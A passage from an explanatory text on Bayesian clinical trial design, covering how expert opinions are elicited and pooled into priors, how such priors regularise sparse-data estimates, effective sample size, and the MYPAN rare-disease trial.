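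That comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts chose them to fit the same answers. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and in one study their score was less than half that of equal weights.

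In the larger collection of 49 studies, performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42. Their advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. The average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The loss of calibration is small, but a trial team worried about overconfidence may not want to accept it to get a narrower prior.

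The weights can also be sensitive to the choice of seed questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights separately for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

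Cooke and colleagues also compared the medians with the true values. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which can be done without seed questions.

Other researchers have been less convinced. Colson and Cooke describe a 2008 test by Robert Clemen, who left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights calculated from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

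Cooke objects that leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is 32% instead of 50%. The effect is real when there are few questions, and leaving out two questions in ten, as Colson and Cooke did, does not remove it completely.

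Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to 58 experts in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. In the median group, the best versions of performance weights had the same calibration score as equal weights (0.36) and higher information scores (around 1.6 against 1.14). These scores came from the same questions that had set the weights, which favoured performance weights. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weights can improve a pool but do not guarantee an improvement. They also found it hard to write questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely.

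The evidence supports using performance weights to get narrower pools without losing much calibration, at least when an analyst has enough good seed questions. However, Cooke is an author of both large favourable analyses, and their main measure is the product of the calibration and information scores, which the method is designed to maximise. Few of the studies resemble a clinical trial. For a rare disease with hardly any settled facts to use as seed questions, an equally weighted linear pool seems the safer default.

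### Comparing the methods in one clinical study

The large databases contain no SHELF groups, so they cannot show whether a formula does better than discussion. Williams and colleagues compared the two while planning a study of whether a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease could detect the disease six months earlier than the standard criteria. The three specialists who took part had all worked on the test, and two had helped write the grant application.

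The specialists first answered ten seed questions individually online, then agreed on a distribution for each question in a SHELF workshop. For the classical model, Williams and colleagues predicted the answer to each question using weights calculated from the other nine. They used three scores: the squared distance between the median and the true value, a logarithmic score based on the distribution's density at the true value, and a quadratic score that also penalises narrow peaks in the wrong place.

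| | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two of the three scores, and the classical model did best on the third. The worst specialist had a squared error of 2,940, so relying on one specialist chosen at random would have been risky. Pooling avoided that risk, which is probably the most useful result of the comparison.

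Three features of the design make the ranking of the methods less convincing. The specialists had already seen the questions before the workshop, where facilitators could clear up misunderstandings, so SHELF may have gained as much from the extra thought and help as from the discussion. The classical model had to predict one left-out question at a time, a procedure Cooke considers biased against that model. Squared error depends on the units, so a question about a percentage near 67 can count for far more than one about a rate of 3 per 100,000.

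The ranking can change with the type of curve fitted to the specialists' answers. Williams (2022), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, later fitted a different type of curve to the same three specialists' answers and scored them again. SHELF now had the best squared error and logarithmic score of the combination methods, but the worst quadratic score. The classical model's weights for the two specialists who passed the cut-off also changed, from 52% and 48% to 73% and 27%.

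Williams also recruited seven doctors who had not worked on the test and gave them seven of the seed questions. The classical model gave one doctor 98% of the weight. The resulting pool had much more accurate medians than equal weights, but equal weights did better on both scores for the whole distribution. Williams also tried using the seed questions to widen or narrow each expert's intervals before combining them. Most intervals needed widening, but the combined results were worse than equal weights on nearly every score.

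The choice of seed questions is another weakness. Some were about how common the disease was in the Netherlands and what share of patients in Ireland were men, and a doctor who knows such figures may not be any better at predicting how a new test will perform. One study with three people and ten questions is enough to show that a comparison is feasible and that relying on a single expert is risky, but not that SHELF is better than the classical model. Finding that out would take many panels, with some using each method.

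### Averaging disagreement or keeping separate priors

In the motor neurone study, the equally weighted pool had two peaks for all three proportions describing the new test. For one proportion, it gave high density to values near 80% and 100%, but little to values near 90%. Williams and colleagues could think of no medical reason for such a gap. The gap arose because the specialists' curves were narrow and centred on different values, and a reader could mistake it for a belief that somebody held.

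A prior with two peaks is reasonable if there are two distinct possibilities, as when GSK's experts thought that a drug might have no effect. If the peaks only reflect two doctors' different guesses, the values in between should get more probability than a linear pool gives them, but less than a logarithmic pool does.

Before choosing a formula, the team should find out why the experts disagree. The three specialists disagreed most about how many of the patients never diagnosed by the standard criteria would test positive on the new test. Those positive results could include both false positives in healthy people and real cases that the criteria had missed. In the workshop, the specialists also turned out to have been unsure what some of the quantities meant. Averaging their answers would have treated that confusion as uncertainty about the disease. A facilitator can instead explain the question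 or split it into two.

Experts sometimes still disagree however much they explain their reasoning. Williams and colleagues mention two alternatives to a single prior: repeating the analysis with each expert's prior, or, if the experts fall into two camps, forming a prior for each camp. In the earlier example of three remissions among ten patients, Doctor A would conclude that there was a 1% chance of a remission rate above 50%, and Doctor B a 77% chance. If the report gave only the pooled answer of 8%, readers who share Doctor B's view would not learn that the trial has yet to refute it.

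Separate analyses with each expert's prior are most useful in small trials, where they show whether the conclusion depends on which expert one believes. With 500 patients, the two doctors would reach almost the same answer.

A single prior is still necessary for some purposes, because a trial can have only one sample size and a body such as NICE has to make one decision about a drug. A linear pool suits these cases because it keeps the experts' disagreement in the calculation, and the team can repeat the calculation with each group's prior to see whether the decision changes. With 15 experts, a separate analysis for each would be too much for most readers, so the team has to group them. It should choose the groups before the data arrive, so that it can't pick whichever grouping makes the result look firmest.

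## How an elicited prior regularises an estimate

Analysts combine the panel's prior with the trial's data. In a small trial, the data alone can give an absurd estimate, such as a risk of exactly zero or an infinite odds ratio, and the prior pulls the estimate towards plausible values. This is a form of regularisation, which means adding information or a penalty to an estimation problem so that sparse data do not yield extreme or undefined estimates. Several standard methods regularise without expert input, so an elicited prior has to improve on those methods as well as on estimates from the data alone.

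### Zero counts

Suppose 12 patients take a new drug and none of them gets a serious infection. The usual estimate of the risk, the maximum-likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed data most probable, which here is 0%. The usual formula for its standard error also gives zero, so the estimate appears certain. But if the true risk were 10%, a group of 12 would have no serious infections 28% of the time. Larger studies have the same problem with rarer events. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that with a true risk of 0.5%, a study of 1,000 patients would have no events about 0.7% of the time.

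Suppose a panel's prior for the risk is a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 18. Its mean is 10% and its central 90% interval runs from about 2% to 23%. If none of 12 patients has the event, the posterior is a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 30, and its mean is 2/32, or 6.25%. This mean is a weighted average of the observed 0%, with a weight of 37.5%, and the prior's 10%, with a weight of 62.5%. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) calls such estimates regularised.

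Doctors often use the Rule of Three instead, which puts an upper 95% limit on the risk at three divided by the number of patients. Analysts can also use a default prior, but they have to choose one:

| Analysis of 0 events in 12 patients | Estimated risk | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observed proportion with the Rule of Three | 0% | 25% |
| Flat prior (a = b = 1) | 7.1% | 20.6% |
| Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) | 3.8% | 14.5% |
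| Elicited prior (a = 2, b = 18) | 6.25% | 14.4% |

The flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, another standard default, both represent having little information, but the flat prior gives nearly twice the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that informative priors are especially valuable here, partly because uninformative ones can lead to conflicting recommendations. They also warn that using upper limits and uninformative priors to be conservative can backfire. For example, an exaggerated limit on a drug's risk might lead doctors to withhold a safe drug.

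### Separation and sparse-data bias

Suppose the trial also has 12 control patients, three of whom get infections. Analysts usually compare the groups with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of infection as a sum of terms, including one for the treatment. The odds of infection are 1/3 in the control group and zero in the treated group, so the estimated odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

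This is an example of separation, in which some combination of the explanatory variables divides the patients with the event from those without it, either completely or except for patients on the boundary. In 1984, Albert and Anderson showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate in logistic regression is infinite for at least one coefficient if and only if the data are separated. More variables provide more ways to separate the patients, so separation can occur even when no single table contains a zero.

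Software may print a finite estimate when the correct one is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) estimates the strength of basketball teams from the early games of a season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs, so the correct estimate for them was minus infinity. A standard program printed −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Anyone who took the output literally would have found no evidence that Philadelphia was weaker than San Antonio, which had won 13 games out of 17.

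Sparse data can also badly inflate an estimate without making it infinite. In *Sparse data bias*, Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016) describe a study of admission to intensive care after joint replacement, in which the odds ratio for smoking rose from 10.6 before adjustment to 65.1 in a model with 12 explanatory variables. The study had 120 admissions, or ten per variable, which is enough by a common rule of thumb. Greenland and his co-authors think the increase probably came from sparse data rather than from removing confounding. Dropping variables until the estimates look plausible is a poor remedy, because the analyst may drop an important confounder and will usually report overly narrow intervals for the remaining variables.

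### A normal prior as a penalty

Let β be the log-odds ratio for the treatment, and ℓ(β) the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data for each value of β. Suppose the elicited prior for β is normal with mean m and variance s². The logarithm of a normal density is −(β − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem therefore gives

log posterior = ℓ(β) − (β − m)²/(2s²) + constant

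Maximum likelihood chooses the β that maximises the first term. The posterior mode, where the posterior peaks, maximises the first term minus a penalty that grows with the square of β's distance from the experts' central value. A smaller s, meaning more confident experts, makes the penalty steeper.

Suppose a large registry has established that the control risk is 25%. With no infections among 12 treated patients, the log-likelihood is −12 log(1 + e^β/3). It keeps rising towards zero as β falls, so it has no maximum. But the penalty grows without limit as β moves away from m, so the log-likelihood minus the penalty has a maximum at a finite β. Suppose the experts' median for the odds ratio is 0.6 and their 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 1.08, which corresponds to m = −0.51 and s = 0.3. The posterior mode is then β = −0.67, or an odds ratio of 0.51.

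The posterior mode is only a summary, while a full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole distribution. When the posterior is close to a normal curve, the mode and the mean nearly coincide, but with very sparse data they may not. In the zero-count example, the posterior for the risk has a mean of 6.25% and a mode of 3.3%.

### Elicited and generic shrinkage

The algebra is the same whether or not m and s came from experts. Ridge regression, a common method for models with many variables, penalises the squares of the coefficients, which amounts to a normal prior centred on no effect. Analysts usually choose the penalty strength that predicts best, without eliciting beliefs about the drug.

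Weakly informative priors are also centred on no effect but are wide enough to rule out only extreme values. Panaro, Mayrink and Demarqui (2026), in *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis*, rescale the explanatory variables and then, by default, give each coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2. This prior gives about 95% probability to ratios between 0.018 and 54.6. They note that a standard deviation of 1 would give narrower posteriors but a greater risk of conflict with the data.

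Firth's method adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to using a Jeffreys prior. Firth designed it to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood, and Kosmidis and Firth proved that in logistic regression it gives finite estimates whenever no explanatory variable is an exact combination of the others. Firth's method pulls predicted risks towards 50%, which is far above what almost any doctor would expect for a rare side effect.

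Greenland and his co-authors prefer priors that an analyst can add to a dataset as artificial patients. Adding one treated patient with the event and one without it, as a separate stratum, is equivalent to using a log-F(2,2) prior, which has a 95% interval from 1/39 to 39 for the odds ratio.

Here is what each method makes of the 12 patients without an infection, still with a control risk of 25%:

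| Method | Pulls the estimate towards | Odds ratio | Risk on the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | – | 0 | 0% |
| Firth | a risk of 50% | 0.12 | 4% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | an odds ratio of 1 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Log-F(2,2) | an odds ratio of 1 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Ridge, as strong as the elicited prior | an odds ratio of 1 | 0.80 | 21% |
| Elicited prior | an odds ratio of 0.6 | 0.51 | 15% |

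All five priors replace the infinite estimate with a finite one. Under the three weak priors, the drug still looks extremely protective, while the two strong ones give different estimates of how protective it is. So experts are not needed just to get a finite estimate, but they are useful if they know something about the size of the effect that a generic prior leaves out.

Choosing the strength of a generic prior also requires judgement. Greenland and colleagues reanalysed a study of childhood leukaemia and fathers' exposure to radiation that included only 24 children. Three of the four children whose fathers had been exposed had leukaemia, compared with one of the other 20.

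| Analysis of the leukaemia study | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57 |
| Firth | 30.3 |
| Prior with a 95% interval from 1/648 to 648 | 22.2 |
| Prior with a 95% interval from 1/39 to 39 | 11.6 |
| Prior with a 95% interval from 1/4 to 4 | 2.4 |

Moving a single exposed child with leukaemia to the unexposed group would cut the maximum-likelihood estimate from 57 to 19, so there is little reason to trust it. We cannot tell from the data whether 11.6 or 2.4 is nearer the truth. Choosing between them depends on how large an effect of radiation was plausible before seeing the data, which is a judgement for people who study radiation and leukaemia.

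Simulations confirm that no generic method is best in every case. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, simulated studies of 100 to 3,000 people with only 5 to 20 expected events. Maximum likelihood, Firth's method and exact logistic regression, which uses no large-sample approximation, all had considerable bias. When the exposure had no effect, the least biased method was a hyper-g prior, which is a normal prior of uncertain width centred on no effect. When the true odds ratio was 4 or 16, log-F priors did better. An analyst would therefore need a rough idea of the true odds ratio to choose the best method.

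The penalty in Firth's method depends on the explanatory variables of the patients who enrol. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* explains that the estimate can fall outside the range between the prior's median and the maximum-likelihood estimate. Sometimes it is more extreme than the maximum-likelihood estimate. An elicited prior, by contrast, stays the same whoever enrols, as long as the analysts fix it before the trial.

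### How wrong the prior can be

A prior introduces bias if its centre is wrong, but it also reduces the chance variation in the estimate. Whether the trade is worthwhile can be worked out exactly in a simple case. In *Default informative priors for effect sizes*, van Zwet (2021) reduces a study to a true effect β, an unbiased and normally distributed estimate b, and the standard error of b. Write v for the square of that standard error. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is

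w m + (1 − w) b, where w = v/(v + s²)

Let d be the distance between the prior's centre m and the true effect. If the same trial were repeated many times, the mean squared error of the posterior mean would be

(1 − w)² v + w² d²

The first term is the variation left over from the data, and the second is the squared bias from the prior. The ordinary estimate b has a mean squared error of v. Substituting for w, the posterior mean is more accurate when

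s⁴v + v²d² < v(v + s²)²

Dividing by v, cancelling s⁴ and dividing by v again leaves d² < v + 2s². The prior therefore helps if its centre is less than √(v + 2s²) from the true value.

In a trial of 40 patients, split equally between two drugs that each bring about 70% into remission, the estimated log-odds ratio has a variance v of roughly 0.5. With s² = 0.09, as in the infection example, the prior improves the estimate if its centre is within √0.68, or 0.82, of the true log-odds ratio. The experts' central odds ratio could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly 2.3 and the prior would still help. With 4,000 patients, v is about 0.005 and the limit falls to 0.43, a factor of about 1.5.

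The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) and the coverage (how often the 95% posterior interval would contain the true effect over repeated trials). Without the prior, the typical error is 0.71 with 40 patients and 0.071 with 4,000, and coverage is 95% in both cases.

| Prior's centre misses by | Factor on the odds ratio | Typical error, 40 patients | Coverage, 40 patients | Typical error, 4,000 patients | Coverage, 4,000 patients |
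|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | over 99% | 0.067 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.28 | over 99% | 0.069 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.52 | 62% | 0.074 | 93% |
| 0.82 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 7% | 0.080 | 91% |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.02 | under 1% | 0.092 | 86% |

A prior has to be more accurate to improve an estimate when data are plentiful than when they are sparse, but with plentiful data it changes the error little either way. With 40 patients, a good prior cuts the typical error by more than half, and a bad one makes it much larger.

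As the prior's error grows, the 95% interval loses coverage well before the posterior mean becomes less accurate than the ordinary estimate. When the prior misses the truth by 0.82, the two estimates are exactly as accurate as each other, but the interval contains the truth only 7% of the time. The interval is narrow because its width is calculated as if the experts' confidence were justified. In the small trial, coverage stays at 95% or better only if the prior misses by no more than about 0.43, roughly half of what the error condition allows.

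If experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, the average squared miss is s², which is always below v + 2s², so their priors improve accuracy on average and their intervals have the right coverage on average. Priors from overconfident experts can still help. In the experiments that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, 30% of true values fell outside subjects' 98% intervals. If clinicians were equally overconfident and their errors followed a normal curve, those errors would be about 2.2 times as spread out as they claimed. In the trial of 40 patients, their priors would still reduce the typical error from 0.71 to 0.58, but only about 65% of the 95% intervals would contain the truth. With 4,000 patients, the same priors would make the estimate slightly worse.

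It is often fairer to compare an elicited prior with generic shrinkage, such as a ridge penalty. If the two have the same width, their mean squared errors differ only through d², so the elicited prior gives the smaller error whenever the experts' central value is nearer the truth than "no effect" is. If the experts expect an odds ratio of 0.6, the true odds ratio must be below about 0.77 for their prior to do better. The ridge penalty gives the better estimate if the drug does nothing, so optimism about new drugs is a particular danger.

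These calculations assume a normal, unbiased estimate, which becomes unrealistic when events are very few. Under separation the ordinary estimate has an infinite error, so any finite estimate has a smaller one. However, Kosmidis and Firth point out that a trial with success-or-failure outcomes has only finitely many possible results. Firth's method gives a finite interval for each result, so a large enough true effect lies outside all of them, whatever the confidence level. The same is true of any prior that keeps every interval finite.

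### Effective sample size

The error condition depends on the distance between the prior's centre and the truth, which nobody knows. Analysts can, however, calculate how strongly the prior will influence the result. They usually measure this by the prior's effective sample size, the number of patients it is equivalent to. The beta prior for the infection risk is equivalent to 20 patients, while the trial has 12.

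For a normal prior, the analyst finds the equivalent number of patients by dividing the variance that a single patient would give by the variance of the prior. If 40 patients give a variance of 0.5, one patient corresponds to a variance of 20. Experts who are 95% sure that the odds ratio lies between 0.33 and 1.08 have a prior variance of about 0.09 on the log scale, so they are claiming to know as much as a trial of about 222 patients (20/0.09) would reveal. Even an interval this wide takes many patients to reach, because log-odds ratios are hard to estimate. The MYPAN specialists' prior for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide was equivalent to only five patients, but Hampson and colleagues put the specialists' prior for the odds ratio at 39 patients in each group.

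For more complicated priors, Morita, Thall and Müller (2008) gave a general definition in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*. It works as follows:

1. Replace the prior by a very vague one with the same mean.
2. Imagine updating the vague prior with data from m patients.
3. Compare the result with the original prior, using the curvature of each log density at the prior mean. A sharper peak has more curvature and represents more information.
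4. Choose the m that makes the two curvatures as close as possible.

For a beta prior, this method gives a + b. Morita and colleagues applied it to a six-parameter model for a trial of two cancer drugs given together, with 60 patients planned. The prior as a whole was equivalent to 1.5 patients, but the parts describing each drug alone were equivalent to 547 and 757, and the part describing their interaction to 0.01. They considered this reasonable because doctors had used each drug extensively but had no clinical data on the combination. If the experts' knowledge had come from trials of about 100 patients each, the same figures would have been a reason to recheck their answers.

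The number also depends on what the prior is combined with. The study of Crohn's disease treatments, *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, equates the same normal prior, with a standard deviation of 1.70, to five patients if the assumed variability, σ, is 3.5, and to 22 patients if σ is 8. The experts' knowledge is the same in both cases, but each patient is less informative when σ is larger, so a trial would need more patients with or without the prior. With censored survival data the unit also changes, and *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) counts events instead of patients.

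Even with the data model fixed, different definitions can disagree. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, compared several, including one based on the prior's variance and a new one of their own, the expected local-information-ratio (ELIR). ELIR divides the curvature of the log prior by the information from one patient at every possible value of the unknown, then averages the ratio over the prior. In their examples, single patients have a variance of 100, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 is worth 100 patients under every definition. Other shapes give less agreement:

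| Prior | Variance method | Morita and colleagues | ELIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 80 | 110 | 85 |
| Student-t, 50 degrees of freedom | 96 | 102 | 96 |
| Equal mixture of normal curves centred on −2 and 2 | 12.5 | 0 | 13.7 |

A Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom has a sharp peak and long tails. The Morita method measures the curvature at the centre and ignores the tails, while the variance method depends mostly on the tails. The mixture resembles a linear pool of two experts who disagree. Each expert's curve has an effective sample size of 25 patients, but the pool is flat at its mean, where the Morita method measures curvature, so that method gives the pool an effective sample size of zero.

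Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test for choosing between definitions. If a prior is worth 20 patients and the trial adds 30, the posterior should on average be worth 50. ELIR always passes this test, but the other definitions fail it for priors like these. This is a good reason to prefer ELIR when planning a trial, because the analysts want to know how many patients the prior can replace. But even ELIR can depend on the scale. A flat prior for a remission rate is worth no patients on the rate scale and two on the log-odds scale.

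These differences are small for the beta and normal priors that elicitation usually produces, but for pooled priors, or mixtures that analysts build to be robust against conflict with the data, they can be large enough to change a trial's planned size. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* therefore calls it essential to report which method produced the number.

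### Is a stable estimate only the prior restated?

Any estimate becomes stable if the data barely affect it. If an analyst ignored the trial and always reported an odds ratio of 0.6, the estimate would not vary by chance. In the trial of 40 patients, the prior counts as another 222, or 85% of the total weight, so the posterior mean mostly reflects what the experts said beforehand. Repeating the trial would give similar estimates each time, but that would not show they were right.

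The objection is correct about stability. By the error formula, the posterior mean is more accurate than the prior's centre alone only if that centre is off by more than about 0.20 on the log odds ratio, a factor of 1.2 on the odds ratio. If the experts are closer than that, data from 40 patients add more noise than information to the point estimate.

This does not mean analysts should return to maximum likelihood, which Sokolova and colleagues note corresponds to a uniform prior. Greenland and colleagues write that accepting the leukaemia study's odds ratio of 57 means having been prepared to believe beforehand that radiation could multiply or divide the risk by a million, an assumption they call absurd. Rejecting that assumption justifies a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd effects, but not the much stronger prior that experts may supply.

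A weakly informative prior is therefore a useful point of comparison. In the infection example, it gave an odds ratio of 0.13, while the elicited prior gave 0.51. Having 12 patients without an event is compatible with both figures, so the trial alone does not establish either. The difference comes from the experts, and readers who doubt them should be able to see it. Analysts can show it by reporting the prior, its effective sample size and the result under a weaker prior next to the main estimate. If the conclusion holds only under the elicited prior, the report should attribute it to the experts' judgement as well as to the trial.

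## Small trials in rare diseases

The statisticians who planned MYPAN published the questions they asked, the answers the experts agreed on and the resulting priors, so readers can trace the trial's final estimates back to what the experts believed beforehand. The funder, Arthritis Research UK, did not want to pay for a trial too small to change anyone's mind, so it financed the elicitation first and agreed to release the rest of the money only if the experts' opinions supported going ahead. The opinions did, and the trial aimed to recruit 40 children, 20 for each drug. A conventional design would have needed 513 for each.

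### Training with a jar of blocks

Hampson and colleagues advertised for experts through the mailing lists of medical societies and wrote to 81 clinics. Consultants were eligible if they had seen, on average, at least one child with polyarteritis nodosa every two years. Twenty-five eligible doctors replied and 15 could attend. Because they volunteered, they may not have been typical of the doctors who treat the disease.

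The meeting began with a review of the evidence from randomised trials in adults and uncontrolled studies in children. After a talk on Bayesian reasoning, the facilitators briefly showed the experts a glass jar of 60 wooden blocks, some pink and some black. Each expert gave the most likely proportion of pink blocks and a value that they were 75% sure the true proportion exceeded. Software plotted the implied prior and gave its effective sample size. Four volunteers then each drew five blocks from a bag, announced how many were pink and put them back, while the others watched the posterior change on a screen. This let the experts practise the whole analysis before answering questions about a drug, with the 20 draws representing 20 patients.

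### Four answers and two priors

Each expert then completed a questionnaire alone. These are the four questions that determined the priors, with the answers that the group eventually agreed on:

1. What is the six-month remission rate on cyclophosphamide? (70%)
2. What rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds? (50%)
3. What is the chance that the remission rate is higher on mycophenolate mofetil than on cyclophosphamide? (30%)
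4. What is the chance that the rate on cyclophosphamide is higher by more than ten percentage points? (30%)

The answers to questions 1 and 2 determine a beta(a, b) distribution for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide. Its peak, (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), must be at 0.70, and a quarter of its probability must lie below 0.50. Solving these two conditions numerically gives a = 3.6 and b = 2.1.

The other two answers determine a normal prior for the log-odds ratio, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Mycophenolate is better if the log-odds ratio is above zero. The probability of this is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and setting it to 0.30 gives μ = −0.52σ. The odds ratio for a gap of ten points depends on the remission rate, so the computer averages over the beta prior and tries values of σ until the probability of such a gap is also 0.30. This gives μ = −0.26 and σ =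 0.5, or a median odds ratio of 0.77 with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 1.75.

Hampson and colleagues treated the cyclophosphamide remission rate and the odds ratio as independent. They did not treat the two remission rates as independent, because a doctor who thinks cyclophosphamide works well will probably expect mycophenolate to work nearly as well. The priors for the cyclophosphamide rate and the odds ratio determine the prior for the mycophenolate rate, whose most likely value is 65%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 90%.

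Fitting four unknown parameters to four answers leaves no spare answers to test the fit. The questionnaire therefore also included direct questions about remission on mycophenolate. The facilitators compared those answers with the derived prior when they met each expert individually, and found only small inconsistencies.

The strength of the prior on the odds ratio is sensitive to the answer to question 4. By a rough calculation, an answer of 25% would have made the prior equivalent to about 50 patients per arm instead of 39, and an answer of 35% would have made it equivalent to about 30. The experts were rounding to the nearest 5%, so a single rounding step could change the prior's strength by about ten patients per arm, half the trial's recruitment target for each arm.

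### Reaching a consensus

The experts initially disagreed widely. One gave mycophenolate a 63% chance of being better and only a 5% chance of being more than ten points worse, while another put these chances at 10% and 50%. Everyone explained their answers to the group, starting with those with the most extreme views, and some experts changed their minds or found that they had misread a question. A facilitator then took the means and medians of the revised answers and asked whether the resulting curves could represent the group. After a night to think it over, a majority accepted the final version.

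Averaging experts' answers can hide disagreement, just as averaging percentiles can. It seems to have done little harm here, since the agreed prior for the odds ratio is about as wide as a linear pool of the two extreme experts' priors would have been. Seeing the effective sample size, the number of patients their opinions were equivalent to, helped by making the experts less certain about the odds ratio.

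### Unsure of the rates but confident about the difference

In its final answers, the group was still much more confident about how the drugs compared than about either drug alone. Its prior for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide was equivalent to data from five patients, so 20 patients in that arm would have supplied most of the information about that rate. But its prior for the odds ratio was equivalent to data from 39 patients per arm, about twice the size of the trial, so the prior would outweigh the data in the comparison of the drugs, which was MYPAN's main purpose.

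If 14 of 20 children had reached remission on each drug, the chance that mycophenolate is no more than ten points worse would have risen from 70% under the experts' prior to only about 77%. If 14 had reached remission on cyclophosphamide and seven on mycophenolate, the prior would have pulled the observed rates of 70% and 35% to posterior estimates of about 62% and 44%, roughly halving the gap. Even so, the chance that mycophenolate is no more than ten points worse would have fallen to about 23%. These approximate calculations support Hampson and colleagues' claim that the prior was not strong enough to override contradictory evidence. A trial of 40 could have shown that mycophenolate was much worse, but it could not have done much to confirm that the drugs were similar.

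The experts claimed to know as much as a trial of 78 children would show, which is surprising because no randomised trial had compared these drugs in children with the disease. This may be partly because doctors seldom expect huge differences between two drugs that both suppress the immune system. That expectation is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about drugs rather than from treating this disease.

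### Adding the MYCYC trial

On the second day, the facilitators introduced MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in ANCA-associated vasculitis, a related disease of the blood vessels. It had randomised 132 adults and eight children. The experts heard about the trial's design and patients, but not its results, which were not yet public. They then judged how similar remission rates would be in MYCYC's and MYPAN's patients. For cyclophosphamide, they agreed on a 55% chance that the rate was higher in MYCYC's patients and a 25% chance that it was more than ten percentage points higher in MYPAN's. For mycophenolate, the probabilities were 50% and 25%.

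The facilitators then revealed that 52 of 70 patients (74%) had reached remission on cyclophosphamide and 51 of 70 (73%) on mycophenolate. Because the experts were unsure how well these results applied to children with polyarteritis nodosa, the model discounted them heavily. The 70 patients in each arm added the equivalent of 12 patients to the prior for cyclophosphamide, for a total of 17, and nine patients per arm to the prior for the odds ratio, for a total of 48 per arm. The most likely remission rates became 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate.

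Asking the experts about the trial's relevance before showing them its results was a good precaution, since they might otherwise have called it relevant because they liked its findings. It also prevented analysts from counting the same patients twice, which happens when experts who have already read a trial include it in their first answers and analysts then add its data. However, the protection was incomplete because the facilitators invited the experts to revise their judgements of relevance after seeing the results.

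Those judgements affected the results. If the experts' answers had been nearly uninformative (50% and 45% for each drug), MYCYC would have added almost nothing. If the experts had instead been fairly confident that cyclophosphamide worked better in children with polyarteritis nodosa than in MYCYC's patients, the most likely rates would have been 80% and 76%.

The figures shown at the meeting also differ from those that appeared later. *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, a review article, gives MYCYC's remission rates as 67% on mycophenolate and 61% on cyclophosphamide. The difference may come from how patients who did not follow the steroid schedule were counted. Another review, *Paediatric anti-neutrophil cytoplasmic antibody (ANCA)-associated vasculitis*, reports that MYCYC's main outcome, like MYPAN's, required patients to follow the schedule. If the earlier figures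 ignored this requirement, they described an outcome that was easier to achieve than MYPAN's. The later figures would have lowered the prior remission rate for cyclophosphamide, because the prior held information equivalent to 17 patients, 12 of them from MYCYC.

### How often a small trial would mislead

Hampson and colleagues also calculated how a decision rule based on the final prior would perform. Under this rule, analysts recommend mycophenolate if there is more than an 80% probability that its remission rate is no more than ten percentage points below cyclophosphamide's. That probability was already 77% before the trial. If the true remission rates were 70% on cyclophosphamide and 60% on mycophenolate, the largest gap the planners would accept, analysts would recommend mycophenolate after 29% of 40-patient trials, compared with 2.5% under the conventional design.

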